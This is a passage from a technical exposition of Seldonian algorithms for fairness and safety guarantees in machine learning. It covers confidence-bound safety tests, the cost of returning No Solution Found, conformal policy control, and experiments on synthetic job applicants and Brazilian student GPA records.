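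The three classifiers from the discussion of dilution show how this happens. A errs on 60% of rare cases, C on 34% and B on 5%. A has the lowest average error, followed by C and then B. If the limit on rare-case errors is 35%, C is the best permitted model. But μ rises whenever the algorithm returns A and falls whenever it returns B, so it settles near 0.008, where A and B have equal scores and C's is slightly worse. The algorithm therefore alternates between A, which breaks the limit, and B, which has a higher average error than C. Using A for about 55% of cases and B for the rest would meet the limit exactly, which is why some published methods return a random mixture of classifiers.

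Rahimi and colleagues summarise the problem in one number, the closure-realization gap. It is roughly the distance between the harm levels that the best multiplier implies and those that an actual best model achieves. If the gap is zero, and the trained models converge as data accumulate, enough data will bring a single model as close as the user likes to both the limit and the best permitted loss. The gap is zero, for example, when the lowest combined score, plotted against μ, is smooth at its peak. With A and B, the plot has a corner there. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that, for the very flexible models they study, no single sample size is enough for every population, so a user can't look up in advance how many records to collect.

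### The Seldonian design

A Seldonian algorithm does not need a universal sample size because it measures the uncertainty about one particular model. The regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 works as follows.

1. It splits the records into D₁, with 20% of them, and D₂, with the other 80%.
2. Using only D₁, it looks for the formula with the lowest mean squared error among those it predicts will pass the test in step 3. This formula is the candidate.
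3. Using only D₂, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's true gap.
4. If the bound is no higher than ε, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

To measure the gap, the algorithm pairs each woman with a man and subtracts his prediction error from hers. If there are more men than women, the extra men go unused. Call the m differences Z₁ to Zₘ, their mean Z̄ and their standard deviation σ. Z̄ is an unbiased estimate of d, and the upper bound is Z̄ plus a margin for sampling error. Thomas and colleagues use two formulas for the bound:

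Student's t-test: Z̄ + t × σ/√m

Hoeffding's inequality: Z̄ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

In the t-test, t is the value that a t-distributed variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. In Hoeffding's inequality, b is the largest possible value of Z minus the smallest. Since the gap must stay between −0.05 and 0.05, the algorithm computes one bound for Z and another for −Z, using δ/2 in each, and takes the larger.

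Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, σ is 1 and δ/2 is 0.025. If no prediction can be wrong by more than 3 points in either direction, the difference between two errors lies between −6 and 6, so b is 12.

| | Student's t-test | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with 1,000 pairs | 1.96 × 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.06 | 12 × √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.52 |
| Pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 | about 1,540 | about 106,000 |
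| What must be true | the sample mean is close to normally distributed | Z never leaves the stated range |

A sample of 1,000 pairs is too small to pass either test at a tolerance of 0.05, even if the measured gap were zero. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 70 times as much data as the t-test here because it holds for every distribution with a range of 12, including one where Z takes only the values −6 and 6.

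The t-test's assumption is often reasonable for GPA errors, because averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution. It can fail badly for rare, severe harms. The earlier dosing rule causes 1,000 units of harm with probability 0.1%, so its true average harm is 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5. About 74% of samples of 300 cases show no harm, and in those samples the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the rule passes. The test therefore wrongly passes the rule at least 74% of the time, although δ allows only 5%. Hoeffding's margin would be about 71 units, so no rule with that range of harm could pass on 300 cases. Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers routinely rely on t-tests, and ask designers of quasi-Seldonian algorithms to state their assumptions clearly.

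### Choosing a candidate that will pass

If the algorithm chose the most accurate formula in step 2, the candidate would often fail and the user would get NSF. The algorithm therefore uses D₁ to estimate the result of the test on D₂. The t-test version doubles the margin in this estimate, because a formula chosen for its small gap in D₁ tends to have a larger one in D₂.

Suppose D₁ contains 2,500 pairs and D₂ contains 10,000, with σ still equal to 1. The margin in the real test will be about 0.020. The search doubles this to about 0.039, so the candidate must have a measured gap of at most 0.011 in D₁. It then passes the real test if its measured gap in D₂ is at most 0.030. A candidate with a true gap of 0.02 would pass about 85% of the time. Without the doubling, the search could choose a candidate with a measured gap of 0.030 in D₁, which would have at most an even chance of passing.

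To rank formulas that it predicts will fail, the algorithm gives each one a score of B² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds ε, where B is the largest possible prediction error. No formula can have a mean squared error above B², so those predicted to fail rank below those predicted to pass, and the search moves towards formulas whose predicted bounds exceed ε by less. The search takes more computation than ordinary least squares. Thomas and colleagues had no difficulty with this in their experiments but say that the extra computation could matter with very large data sets.

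Penalties can still be useful in step 2. With plenty of data, the basic algorithm returns formulas whose gaps are just under ε, and the university might prefer a smaller gap if accuracy fell only slightly. One of the 2019 algorithms therefore adds a penalty to the objective. A poor choice of λ may lead to a worse candidate or to NSF, but the candidate must still pass the same test.

The design works for any harm that can be measured as an average over cases, provided the user can supply an unbiased estimate of that average from the records. Other researchers have since applied the design to language models.

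### Why the failure probability is at most δ

Let U be the upper confidence bound on g. For any model fixed in advance, the chance that U falls below the true value of g is at most δ.

Once D₁ is known, the candidate is fixed. If the candidate's true g is zero or below, the algorithm can't fail, because returning either the candidate or NSF is acceptable. If its true g is above zero, the algorithm fails only if the candidate passes the test, which requires U ≤ 0 and so puts U below the true g. Because D₂ is independent of D₁, and therefore of the choice of candidate, U falls below the true g with probability at most δ. This limit holds whichever candidate D₁ produces, so it also holds for the overall probability of failure.

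The proof does not depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate, so the guarantee would be the same if step 2 used a neural network, a penalty or a guess. The proof is exact when it uses Hoeffding's inequality and the records are independent and come from one population. With the t-test, the bound on U holds only approximately, and so does the conclusion.

Using δ/2 for each side of the gap is more cautious than the proof requires. A formula's true gap can't be both above 0.05 and below −0.05, so an unacceptable formula violates only one limit, and its chance of passing the test for that limit is at most δ/2. Using δ on each side would still keep the failure probability within δ and would cut the t-test margin in the earlier example from 0.062 to 0.052.

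When the user sets several limits, the candidate has to pass a test for each one. A candidate that breaks a limit passes that limit's test with probability at most δ, so it passes all the tests with probability at most δ. The chances of failure don't add up across limits, as they can for an algorithm that only meets each requirement separately. More limits do make NSF more likely, because an acceptable candidate has more tests that it could fail by bad luck.

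### Why the test data must stay untouched

The university splits its data and chooses a formula from only 20% of the records so that only one formula reaches the test. If it used all the records to find the most accurate formula that appears safe, it would again face the problem of many candidates. Thomas and colleagues put the probability of returning an unsafe model at up to min(1, δ × |Θ|), where |Θ| is the number of models. A linear formula can have infinitely many combinations of weights, so the worst-case probability is 1.

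For the same reason, the algorithm can test only one candidate on D₂. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a Seldonian-style algorithm that returns NSF as soon as its candidate fails, because testing another would create a multiple comparisons problem. If the university tested up to five unacceptable formulas on D₂, the chance that at least one passed could reach 25%. A user who gets NSF, adds a variable and reruns the algorithm on the same records has tested a second candidate, and may not notice the mistake.

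An algorithm can test several models if it corrects for the number of tests. Hou and colleagues do this with learn-then-test, which treats each pair of thresholds as a separate hypothesis. The simplest correction for 100 pairs is to test each at δ/100, which makes Hoeffding's margin about 60% wider when δ = 0.05. The correction is practical when the list of settings is short and fixed in advance, but it doesn't suit a search over all possible weights.

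### The cost of NSF

An algorithm that always returns NSF meets the requirement without learning anything. Thomas and colleagues reply that a designer should look for an algorithm that meets the requirement and also scores well on the objective, which should give this trivial algorithm a low score. This is reasonable for designers, but users still need to know the solution rate.

Because the algorithm can return NSF, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 does not mean that a returned model has a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose no acceptable formula exists and 1,000 universities each run the algorithm. About 950 might get NSF and 50 might get a formula. All 50 formulas would be unacceptable, yet the algorithm would have met its requirement, because only 5% of runs failed. The chance that a returned model is acceptable depends on how often the algorithm proposes good candidates, which the guarantee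 doesn't cover.

In the diabetes example, NSF means the patient stays on the dosing rule the doctor has already set. But if a university's current admissions procedure underrates women, NSF leaves that harm in place. Thomas and colleagues accept that their approach may not be viable where no acceptable fallback exists.

Thomas and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which the algorithm could return a model unless the data showed with high confidence that it was harmful. This would reverse the burden of proof. With 1,000 pairs and a t-test margin of 0.06, a formula with a measured gap of 0.08 would be allowed, because its true gap could plausibly be as low as 0.02. Such an algorithm could always return a model, but they do not think its guarantee would be satisfying. They also reject the idea that a shortage of data justifies going back to ordinary least squares.

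### Unlisted harms and changing populations

The test checks only for harms that someone wrote down. Adding a second g, for instance for students from poor schools, covers one omitted harm and provably does not weaken the guarantee. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an algorithm by Satija and colleagues (2021) that compares a new policy with the existing one on several objectives and guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy is no worse on any of them.

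A change in the population can also make a formula unacceptable, even if the formula stays the same. Suppose a formula underestimates women from state schools by 0.08 points on average and is right on average for everyone else. If half of the women come from state schools, the overall gap is 0.04, which is within the tolerance. If the share rises to three quarters, the gap becomes 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance. The original test result was correct for the old population but does not apply to the new one.

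Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended the Seldonian approach to this situation, which they call demographic shift: the mix of groups changes, but the people within each group remain similar. In the example, a guarantee is still possible if the university knows that at most 60% of the women will come from state schools. The largest possible gap is then 0.048, and the algorithm can test the formula against that worst case. This requires a wider margin or a stricter choice of formula, and the university must be right about the 60%. A redesigned exam would be harder to handle, because it could change the errors within each group. Chandak and colleagues (2020) developed another version, also with a candidate search and a safety test, for decision problems that change over time. Both extensions replace the assumption that the population stays the same with an assumption about how it changes.

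### Regulating an existing policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and determines how far a new, optimised policy may depart from it. Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold so that the expected error on the next case stays below a chosen level. Here the threshold limits how much more likely the new policy can be to take any given action than the safe policy is.

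Suppose a system answers medical questions either boldly or cautiously. The safe policy gives bold answers 10% of the time, and the optimised policy 60%. In the safe policy's records, 20% of bold answers and 5% of cautious ones contained a false claim. To estimate the optimised policy's error rate, the method counts each recorded bold answer six times (0.6/0.1) and each cautious one 0.44 times (0.4/0.9). The estimated rate is 14%, compared with 6.5% for the safe policy. If the user will accept 10%, the system can give bold answers about a third of the time. The actual method also adjusts conservatively for limited data.

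The method accepts an intermediate policy only if that policy and every more cautious one it evaluated satisfy the tolerance. Without this requirement, estimating every policy's risk and choosing the boldest one that looked safe would bring back selection error. When the system is in use, it draws actions from one policy and rejects some of them, so that the actions it takes follow the permitted mixture. This takes extra computation but no retraining, and the user can change the tolerance later.

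The method can therefore produce a partial change, whereas a Seldonian algorithm returns either its candidate or No Solution Found (NSF). But the user needs to start with a safe policy and records of its actions. The method accounts for the change in behaviour that the new policy introduces, but assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before.

The two guarantees also differ. Conformal policy control keeps the expected loss at or below a tolerance α, averaged over both the calibration data and new cases. With α = 10%, a method would satisfy this guarantee if it had a 5% error rate when run with half of all possible data sets and a 15% error rate with the other half. It would not satisfy a Seldonian requirement with a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, because half of its runs would exceed the limit, and δ allows at most 5%. Conversely, an algorithm with a 10% error rate in 95% of runs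 and a 100% error rate in the rest would meet the Seldonian requirement, but its expected error rate would be 14.5%, which is above α.

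## A synthetic experiment where the true answer is known

Thomas and colleagues began with invented job applicants because nobody can compute a model's true harm for real students. They chose the probability distributions, so they could calculate the true gap in mean errors for any model and count how often each algorithm exceeded the limit.

### The applicants

An employer wants to predict applicants' aptitude from a score given to their résumés. The records of past applicants contain this score and the person's actual aptitude, as judged from later performance. They also state whether the person belonged to group A or group B, which could be women and men. New résumés do not state the group, so the model can use only the score. Some companies already use similar predictions to decide which applications a person will read.

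Half of the applicants belong to each group. Aptitude, Y, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score, X, equals aptitude plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has the same distribution in both groups, so a résumé is equally informative about members of either group. The employer knows none of this and has only the records.

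The model is linear and multiplies the score by a slope, s. The discrimination statistic, d, is again the difference in mean errors, here A's minus B's.

### The best line and its gap

Across all applicants, the average of X² is 3, the average of Y² is 2 and the average of XY is 2. The mean squared error of a line through the origin is therefore

E[(sX − Y)²] = 3s² − 4s + 2.

Moving the whole line up or down by c would add c² to this error. It would leave d unchanged, because both groups' predictions would move by the same amount. Only the slope matters for d. The mean score is 1 in A and −1 in B, the same as the mean aptitudes, so the mean error is s − 1 in A and 1 − s in B. Subtracting one from the other gives

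d = 2s − 2.

Least squares, the standard learner here, picks a slope of 2/3, which has the lowest error. Its error is 0.67 and d is −0.67. On average, the line underrates members of A by a third of a point and overrates members of B by the same amount. Unlimited data would not help, since these are already the true averages.

Substituting s = 1 + d/2 into the first formula shows what a smaller gap costs:

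mean squared error = 1 + d + 0.75d².

| Model | d | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, slope 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Slope 0.83 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| Slope 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Slope 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A separate line for each group | 0 | 0.50 |

Halving the gap raises the error by only 0.08, but removing the other half adds a further 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best permitted line has a slope of 0.95, and its error is 36% higher than that of least squares. According to the UMass Amherst tutorial, an algorithm with a guarantee will typically perform "slightly worse" than one without, but the loss in performance is much larger in this example.

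### Why least squares favours group B

A very high résumé score usually reflects some talent and some luck. To keep squared errors low, the line corrects for luck by pulling every prediction a third of the way towards the overall mean of 0, which statisticians call shrinkage. But the right value to shrink towards is 1 for someone in A and −1 for someone in B. The model isn't given the group, so it shrinks everyone towards the same value, which pulls A's predictions down too far and B's up too far.

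In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues describe two ways an algorithm can return a harmful model even when no part of the objective rewards harm. If a harmful model and a harmless one score equally well, the algorithm might return either. If the harmful model happens to score better, the algorithm will tend to return it. The job applicants are an example of the second case, because the objective doesn't reward the gap, but any line with a smaller gap has a higher error.

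The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If the groups' mean aptitudes differ by Δ and everything else stays the same, least squares gives

d = −Δ / (2 + Δ²/4).

With Δ = 2, this is the −0.67 above. With Δ = 0.5 it is −0.24, and with Δ = 0.2 it is just within the tolerance of 0.1. Less noise also shrinks the gap, and a perfectly accurate résumé score would remove it. A difference of two standard deviations between groups is very large. The example shows that least squares can treat a group badly even when the group is half the population and nobody intends harm, but it doesn't show how often real data produce gaps this big.

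### Four explanations that fail

Someone who found such a gap in practice would probably suspect the data first. Thomas and colleagues consider several common explanations and can reject each one because they control the example.

Unequal group sizes cannot be the cause, because the groups are the same size both in the training data and among future applicants. But imbalance would increase the error for the smaller group. If A made up 10% of applicants, the best line would underrate its members by 0.76 on average and overrate members of B by 0.08.

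The recorded aptitudes are the true ones, and future applicants come from the same distribution as past applicants, so the cause is not biased labels or distribution shift either.

To test whether small samples were the cause, Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 independent training sets of 1,000 applicants each, fitted a least squares line to every set, and computed its true d. The mean was −0.67, the same as with unlimited data. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a slope implies that about 95% of the sets should give a d between −0.73 and −0.61, so an unlucky sample explains very little of the size of d.

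The remaining suspect is the straight line itself. The supplement rejects this explanation on the grounds that 2x/3 is the best possible prediction for every score x. That is not quite right, because the two groups together do not form a single normal distribution. The best prediction for an applicant known to be in A is (x + 1)/2, and for one in B it is (x − 1)/2. An applicant with score x belongs to A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Weighting the two predictions by these probabilities gives

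x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For a score of 1, the result is 0.73, while the line gives 0.67. By numerical calculation, this ideal curve has an error of about 0.66 and a d of about −0.65, barely different from the line's values. The supplement's conclusion therefore survives. A more flexible model would not remove the gap, and even the best curve with d = 0 would have an error of about 0.96.

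### Telling the model who is in which group

If the model may use group membership, accuracy and equal mean errors no longer conflict. The employer can fit one line to A's records and another to B's. With enough data, the lines become (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2. Each line shrinks predictions towards its own group's mean, so the mean error is zero in both groups and d is zero. The mean squared error is 0.5, lower than any model limited to the résumé score can achieve.

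Thomas and colleagues set three conditions for relying on this remedy. One is that the employer must know each new applicant's group, which résumés often omit.

The employer also needs enough records in every group. Besides random noise, small samples add error that does not cancel out over many trials. In a different invented population, Thomas and colleagues fitted separate lines to five people from each group, and d averaged 0.42 over 1,000 trials. Working out how many records are enough takes further data analysis. According to the preprint, fitting separate lines also wastes data, especially when there are many groups, because nothing learned from one group improves the line for another.

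The final condition concerns how the user weighs errors. The supplement's full definition of d applies a utility function to each error, which can count an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. Least squares makes the mean error zero in each group, but not the mean utility. Suppose underestimates count double and errors are normal. The mean utility is then −0.40 for a group whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.28 for a group with a standard deviation of 0.7. The gap of 0.12 is above the tolerance, even though both groups have a mean error of zero.

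There may also be a legal or moral objection to giving two applicants with identical scores predictions a full point apart because of their group. The supplement notes that training separate classifiers for different groups violates the machine learning community's definition of disparate treatment, which requires that a model be learned without access to group membership. Read strictly, that definition also excludes the constrained learner, because it needs group membership in the training records to measure d, although its finished line does not use it.

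### How much depends on the definition of harm

One argument for least squares is that it treats equally able people alike on average. Noise averages out to zero, so applicants with aptitude y receive a mean prediction of sy in both groups. Separate lines give a member of A a prediction one point higher, on average, than an equally able member of B. The constrained line with a slope of 0.95 treats equally able people alike on average and also keeps d within 0.1, so an employer who cares about both might accept its higher error.

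The employer could not also demand similar mean *predictions* for the two groups, because their mean aptitudes differ by 2 points, far more than twice the tolerance. Thomas and colleagues observe that a Seldonian algorithm given both limits should return No Solution Found (NSF) with high probability.

How the employer uses the predictions determines whether a limit on d changes anyone's prospects. Every line with a positive slope ranks the applicants in the same order, so a recruiter who reads the 100 applications with the highest predictions will read the same 100 whether the predictions come from least squares or the constrained line.

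If the recruiter reads every application with a predicted aptitude of at least 1, the two lines select different shares of each group. Under least squares, an applicant needs a score of 1.5 to qualify, which 36% of A and 3.9% of B reach. The shares who really have an aptitude of at least 1 are 50% of A and 2.3% of B. With the constrained line, a score of about 1.05 is enough, and 49% of A and 7.3% of B qualify. Group A is now close to its true share, but group B, which least squares already favoured, is further above its own, because equal mean errors across whole groups do not ensure equal errors near a cut-off.

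### The penalty coefficient

The formula for the error also shows why the penalty coefficient of about 4.9 that Thomas and colleagues report for these applicants does not match their printed objective. With unlimited data, a penalty of λ|d| leads the algorithm to minimise

1 + d + 0.75d² + λ|d|.

For any λ below 1, the minimum is at |d| = (1 − λ)/1.5, which equals 0.1 when λ = 0.85. When λ is 1 or more, the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy, and the best line has no gap. Penalties of 2, 4 and 8 should therefore give the same line in large samples. Thomas and colleagues tested these values and report that larger ones produced smaller gaps.

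A penalty on d² fits that pattern better. The minimum would then be at |d| = 1/(1.5 + 2λ), which gives gaps of 0.18, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three values of λ and a gap of 0.1 at λ = 4.25. This still doesn't match the preprint, which gives 4.9 in the text and 4.0 in a figure caption. The figures of 0.85 and 4.25 were calculated from the formulas and the stated distributions and are not published results. The code that Thomas and colleagues released with the article should show which penalty they used.

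The strength of the argument depends on the form of the penalty. With the penalty as printed, any λ of 0.85 or more would satisfy the limit in large samples, and too large a λ would raise the error from 0.91 to 1 at most, so a cautious user could choose a high value. With a squared penalty, the gap keeps shrinking as λ grows, so the user has to find the right value more precisely.

### Two hundred trials at each sample size

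For the main comparison, Thomas and colleagues varied the number of applicants from 100 to 1,000,000 and ran 200 trials at each size. They set the tolerance ε at 0.1 and the permitted failure probability δ at 0.05.

| Algorithm | When it returned a model | Gap in mean errors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | always | close to −0.67 on average |
| Penalty with λ = 2, 4 or 8 | always | often above 0.1 in small samples |
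| Quasi-Seldonian, with Student's t-test | more often than not from about 10,000 applicants | above 0.1 in fewer than 5% of trials |
| Seldonian, with Hoeffding's inequality | more often than not from about 300,000 applicants | never above 0.1 |

Least squares fails because the solution it converges to has a true gap of 0.67, which is above the limit of 0.1. More data therefore makes failure more certain.

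The penalty method can fail even when its target is right, because it equalises mean errors in the sample and not in the population. If the penalty is strong enough to make the measured gap exactly zero, the true gap still varies between data sets, with a standard deviation of about 2/√m, where m is the number of applicants. The true gap exceeds 0.1 in roughly 60% of data sets with 100 applicants, about 11% with 1,000, and almost none with 10,000. In large samples, a user who chooses λ so that the *average* gap is exactly 0.1 does worse than one who forces the measured gap to zero, because about half of the data sets will produce a gap above 0.1.

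The same arithmetic shows that the safety test requires extra data. With 2,000 applicants, the strong penalty would keep the true gap within the limit in about 97% of data sets, more than the 95% that δ requires, while the t-test version still returns NSF most of the time. An employer using the penalty would probably get an acceptable line, but only someone who knew the true distributions could calculate that probability. An employer who waits for 10,000 applicants does so to get evidence that the line is acceptable.

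The split between candidate selection and the safety test explains the figure of 10,000. Of those applicants, 8,000 go to the safety test, where they form 4,000 pairs. The difference between two errors in a pair has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the t-test's margin is 0.044. A candidate therefore passes if its measured gap is no more than 0.056. With 1,000 applicants, there are only 400 pairs and the margin is about 0.14, so even a line with a measured gap of zero would fail.

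Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar margin, 0.047, with 300,000 applicants if the user sets the range of possible differences at 12 points. Few employers have that many records. The Seldonian Toolkit, a later software library for building Seldonian algorithms, supports only quasi-Seldonian ones, according to its tutorial.

An algorithm cannot fail in a trial where it returns NSF, so the Hoeffding version's low failure rate in small samples mostly reflects how rarely it returned a line. At sample sizes where it returned a line in every trial, 200 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%.

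The t-test's main assumption also holds exactly in the invented population, whereas in most applications it is only approximate. For any line, the errors within each group follow a normal distribution, so the differences between paired errors do too. The trials confirm that the quasi-Seldonian algorithm works when this assumption holds, but they provide little evidence about rare, severe harms, such as those of the earlier dosing rule.

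## Experiments on student records and other real data

Researchers who use real data can't be suspected of choosing distributions to produce a gap, but they also don't know the true gap. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's mean GPA over the first three semesters of university from scores on nine entrance exams. They again measured harm with the discrimination statistic d, which is women's mean prediction error minus men's. They set the tolerance ε to 0.05 grade points and the permitted failure probability δ to 0.05.

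### Predicting grades

The three standard learners were least squares, a small neural network with ten hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Thomas and colleagues also ran a penalty method with two values of λ and three versions of their quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Two of those versions used the same penalties when searching for a candidate.

| Algorithm | d, in grade points |
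|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, no penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

If the data contain as many women as men, least squares predictions are on average about 0.14 points too low for women and about 0.14 too high for men. The neural network and the random forest have almost the same gaps, even though they can fit curves. This agrees with the result for the synthetic job applicants, where the best possible curve was hardly better than a straight line.

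The quasi-Seldonian formulas are not more accurate for everyone, which Thomas and colleagues call a common misreading of their chart. As with the job applicants, narrowing the gap raises the squared error. They describe the increase as slight and show it only as bars on a chart, but the penalty results allow a rough estimate. For linear formulas, the lowest achievable error rises with the square of the distance s between the chosen gap and the least squares gap. The penalty method therefore minimises

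k × s² + λ × (0.28 − s),

and the minimum is at s = λ/(2k). With λ = 1 the gap moved by 0.24, so k is about 2.1. That value predicts a move of 0.024 for λ = 0.1, which matches the reported −0.26. The cost k × s² is then about 0.12 squared grade points. Adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35 points to every prediction would have the same effect.

This estimate assumes that the penalty applied to the absolute gap, as in the printed formula, and that training had converged. A squared penalty fitted the synthetic results better but cannot reproduce both of these figures.

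The positive signs in the last three rows are odd. An accurate formula's value should be at the negative edge of the permitted range, which is nearest to −0.28. Either the search went past zero and lost accuracy unnecessarily, or the supplement lists absolute values for these algorithms.

### One data set, 43,303 times

Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's GPA by training each algorithm on the other 43,302 students. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a formula all 43,303 times they were trained.

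That number provides very little evidence about the guarantee. Any two of the training sets differ by a single student, so the algorithm solved almost the same problem 43,303 times. The guarantee applies to fresh draws of the data set, and the study contains only one. An algorithm that failed on half of all data sets would have had a nearly even chance of the same clean record. The evidence for the guarantee in this application comes mainly from the proof and the size of the sample. With equal numbers of women and men and prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the safety test would have about 17,000 pairs and a margin of about 0.017. A candidate with a measured gap of up to 0.033 would pass, which is consistent with the reported 0.03.

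The penalty method with λ = 1 also stayed within the limit, with a measured gap of 0.04. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a properly tuned penalty can prevent significant discrimination, but they argue from the error bars that this one exceeds 0.05 with a probability greater than δ. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.008, so a formula with a true gap of exactly 0.05 would show a measured gap of 0.04 or less about 10% of the time. Because the published figure is rounded, that probability could be anywhere from 3%, if the measured gap was 0.035, to 26%, if it was 0.045. The claim may be right, but testing it would require counting the failures across many fresh data sets.

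The clearest advantage of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm here is that the user does not have to find λ. A penalty of 0.1 alone left nearly the whole gap, while the quasi-Seldonian version with the same penalty reduced it to 0.03. A user who tested several values on held-out students would probably have found one near λ = 1, but this would have required extra data analysis.

The comparison did not include a learner constrained on the sample, which would not need a λ either. With this many students, the measured gap is a good estimate of the true gap, so such a learner might have done about as well. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of stating a limit from the benefit of the safety test.

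### Five definitions of fairness

A second study on the same students is a better test of the guarantee, because Thomas and colleagues varied the amount of data and repeated the training many times. The classifiers predicted whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. All were linear and used exam scores but not the student's sex. The researchers imposed one limit at a time. In the table, a positive prediction is a prediction of 3.0 or more.

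| Definition | What the limit required |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | the sex with fewer positive predictions gets them at no less than 80% of the other's rate |
| Demographic parity | the two rates of positive predictions differ by at most 15 percentage points |
| Equal opportunity | the false negative rates differ by at most 20 points |
| Predictive equality | the false positive rates differ by at most 20 points |
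| Equalised odds | the gaps in both error rates add up to at most 35 points |

These tolerances are illustrative, and some are loose. For example, a classifier that wrongly rejects 20% of capable men and 40% of capable women meets the limit for equal opportunity.

Disparate impact also needs a different test, because it is a ratio and has no unbiased estimate. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each sex's rate and combines them. If women's rate is between 50% and 54% and men's is between 56% and 60%, the ratio is at least 50/60, or about 0.83, and the classifier passes.

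For each sample size, the researchers ran 250 trials. In each trial, they drew a random training set, trained every algorithm on it, and tested the resulting classifiers on a larger set of the remaining students. Small training sets drawn this way share few students, so the trials are much closer to independent than the leave-one-out folds are. An algorithm that failed 5% of the time would fail in about 12 or 13 trials.

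The researchers compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian classifier with five standard ones, including logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and with two methods designed for fairness. They recorded accuracy, solution rate and failure rate.

Fairlearn takes a tolerance similar to ε and can enforce any fairness definition that can be written as linear limits on quantities such as error rates. The version Thomas and colleagues used implemented only demographic parity and equalised odds. For the other three definitions, they enforced equalised odds instead, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

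Fairness Constraints is designed to prevent disparate impact. Limiting the ratio directly is a hard optimisation problem, so the method limits the covariance between a person's sex and the classifier's output. No simple formula gives the covariance limit that corresponds to a ratio of 80%, so the researchers again tried limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A user would have much the same difficulty choosing this limit as choosing λ.

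Two methods and five definitions give ten comparisons, but only three test a method on a definition it was built to enforce. The other seven are weak evidence against the methods. Equal error rates do not produce equal rates of positive predictions if women and men reach a GPA of 3.0 at different rates, so Fairlearn could enforce its substitute constraint perfectly and still break the limit on disparate impact. A tolerance of 1 imposes no limit, since two rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge these mismatches and say they report every combination to show when a method happens to succeed. UMass Amherst's web page omits this context when it calls every non-Seldonian algorithm "wildly unfair" under at least one of the five definitions.

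The results are more informative when each method is tested on a fairness definition it was designed to enforce. On small training sets, Thomas and colleagues found that Fairlearn often broke the limit on demographic parity and Fairness Constraints often broke the limit on disparate impact. Learners that enforce a limit only on the training sample are prone to such failures. The standard classifiers typically broke the limits at every sample size. Both Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% for all five fairness definitions.

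At small sample sizes, the Seldonian classifiers did so partly by returning NSF. The results are published as curves without a table of numbers, and the article and its supplement describe the guarantee's effect on performance differently. According to the caption in the article, the classifiers needed a reasonable amount of data and lost no significant accuracy. In the supplement, Thomas and colleagues write that the guarantee leads to low accuracy and low solution rates in some cases. They add that with enough data the accuracy is comparable to that of the best alternatives, which are often unfair. They also suggest ways to reduce the loss in performance, such as using a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality.

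Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* recreates this experiment with the same students' data, using the later Seldonian Toolkit instead of the original custom code. The tutorial comes from the same university group, so it is a useful check on the software but not an independent replication.

### Tutoring, loans and reoffending

In the student data, the correct answer is known for every case, but many organisations only have records of what happened after the decisions they made. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. An offline contextual bandit is a problem of this kind. Each record contains facts about a case, the action someone took and the reward that followed, and the algorithm must find a better policy from those records alone.

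In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) applied the Seldonian design to this problem. Their algorithm, RobinHood, uses 40% of the training data to choose a candidate policy and 60% for the safety test. It estimates a new policy's reward by reweighting the recorded actions, much as conformal policy control does. They prove the usual guarantee for each limit, and also that the chance of NSF falls to zero as data accumulate, provided that some policy satisfies the limits by some margin.

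The tutoring experiment used an invented mathematical operation so that nobody would know it beforehand. A $ B means B multiplied by A/10, with A/10 rounded up, so 16 $ 4 is 8. Participants read one of three tutorials and then answered ten questions. One explained the operation in code, with worked examples. Another explained it in a convoluted way, with fewer examples. The third gave men a plain definition and women a wrong one.

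One version of the experiment used two tutorials and 1,988 participants. The other used all three tutorials and all 2,581 participants, 1,403 women and 1,178 men. Metevier and colleagues deliberately diluted the women's results in this version by reweighting the sample to represent a population that was 80% men. Suppose that men average 9 correct answers after the biased tutorial and women average 2, while everyone averages 7 after the tutorial in code. The biased tutorial then has the higher overall average, 7.6, and a standard learner would choose it.

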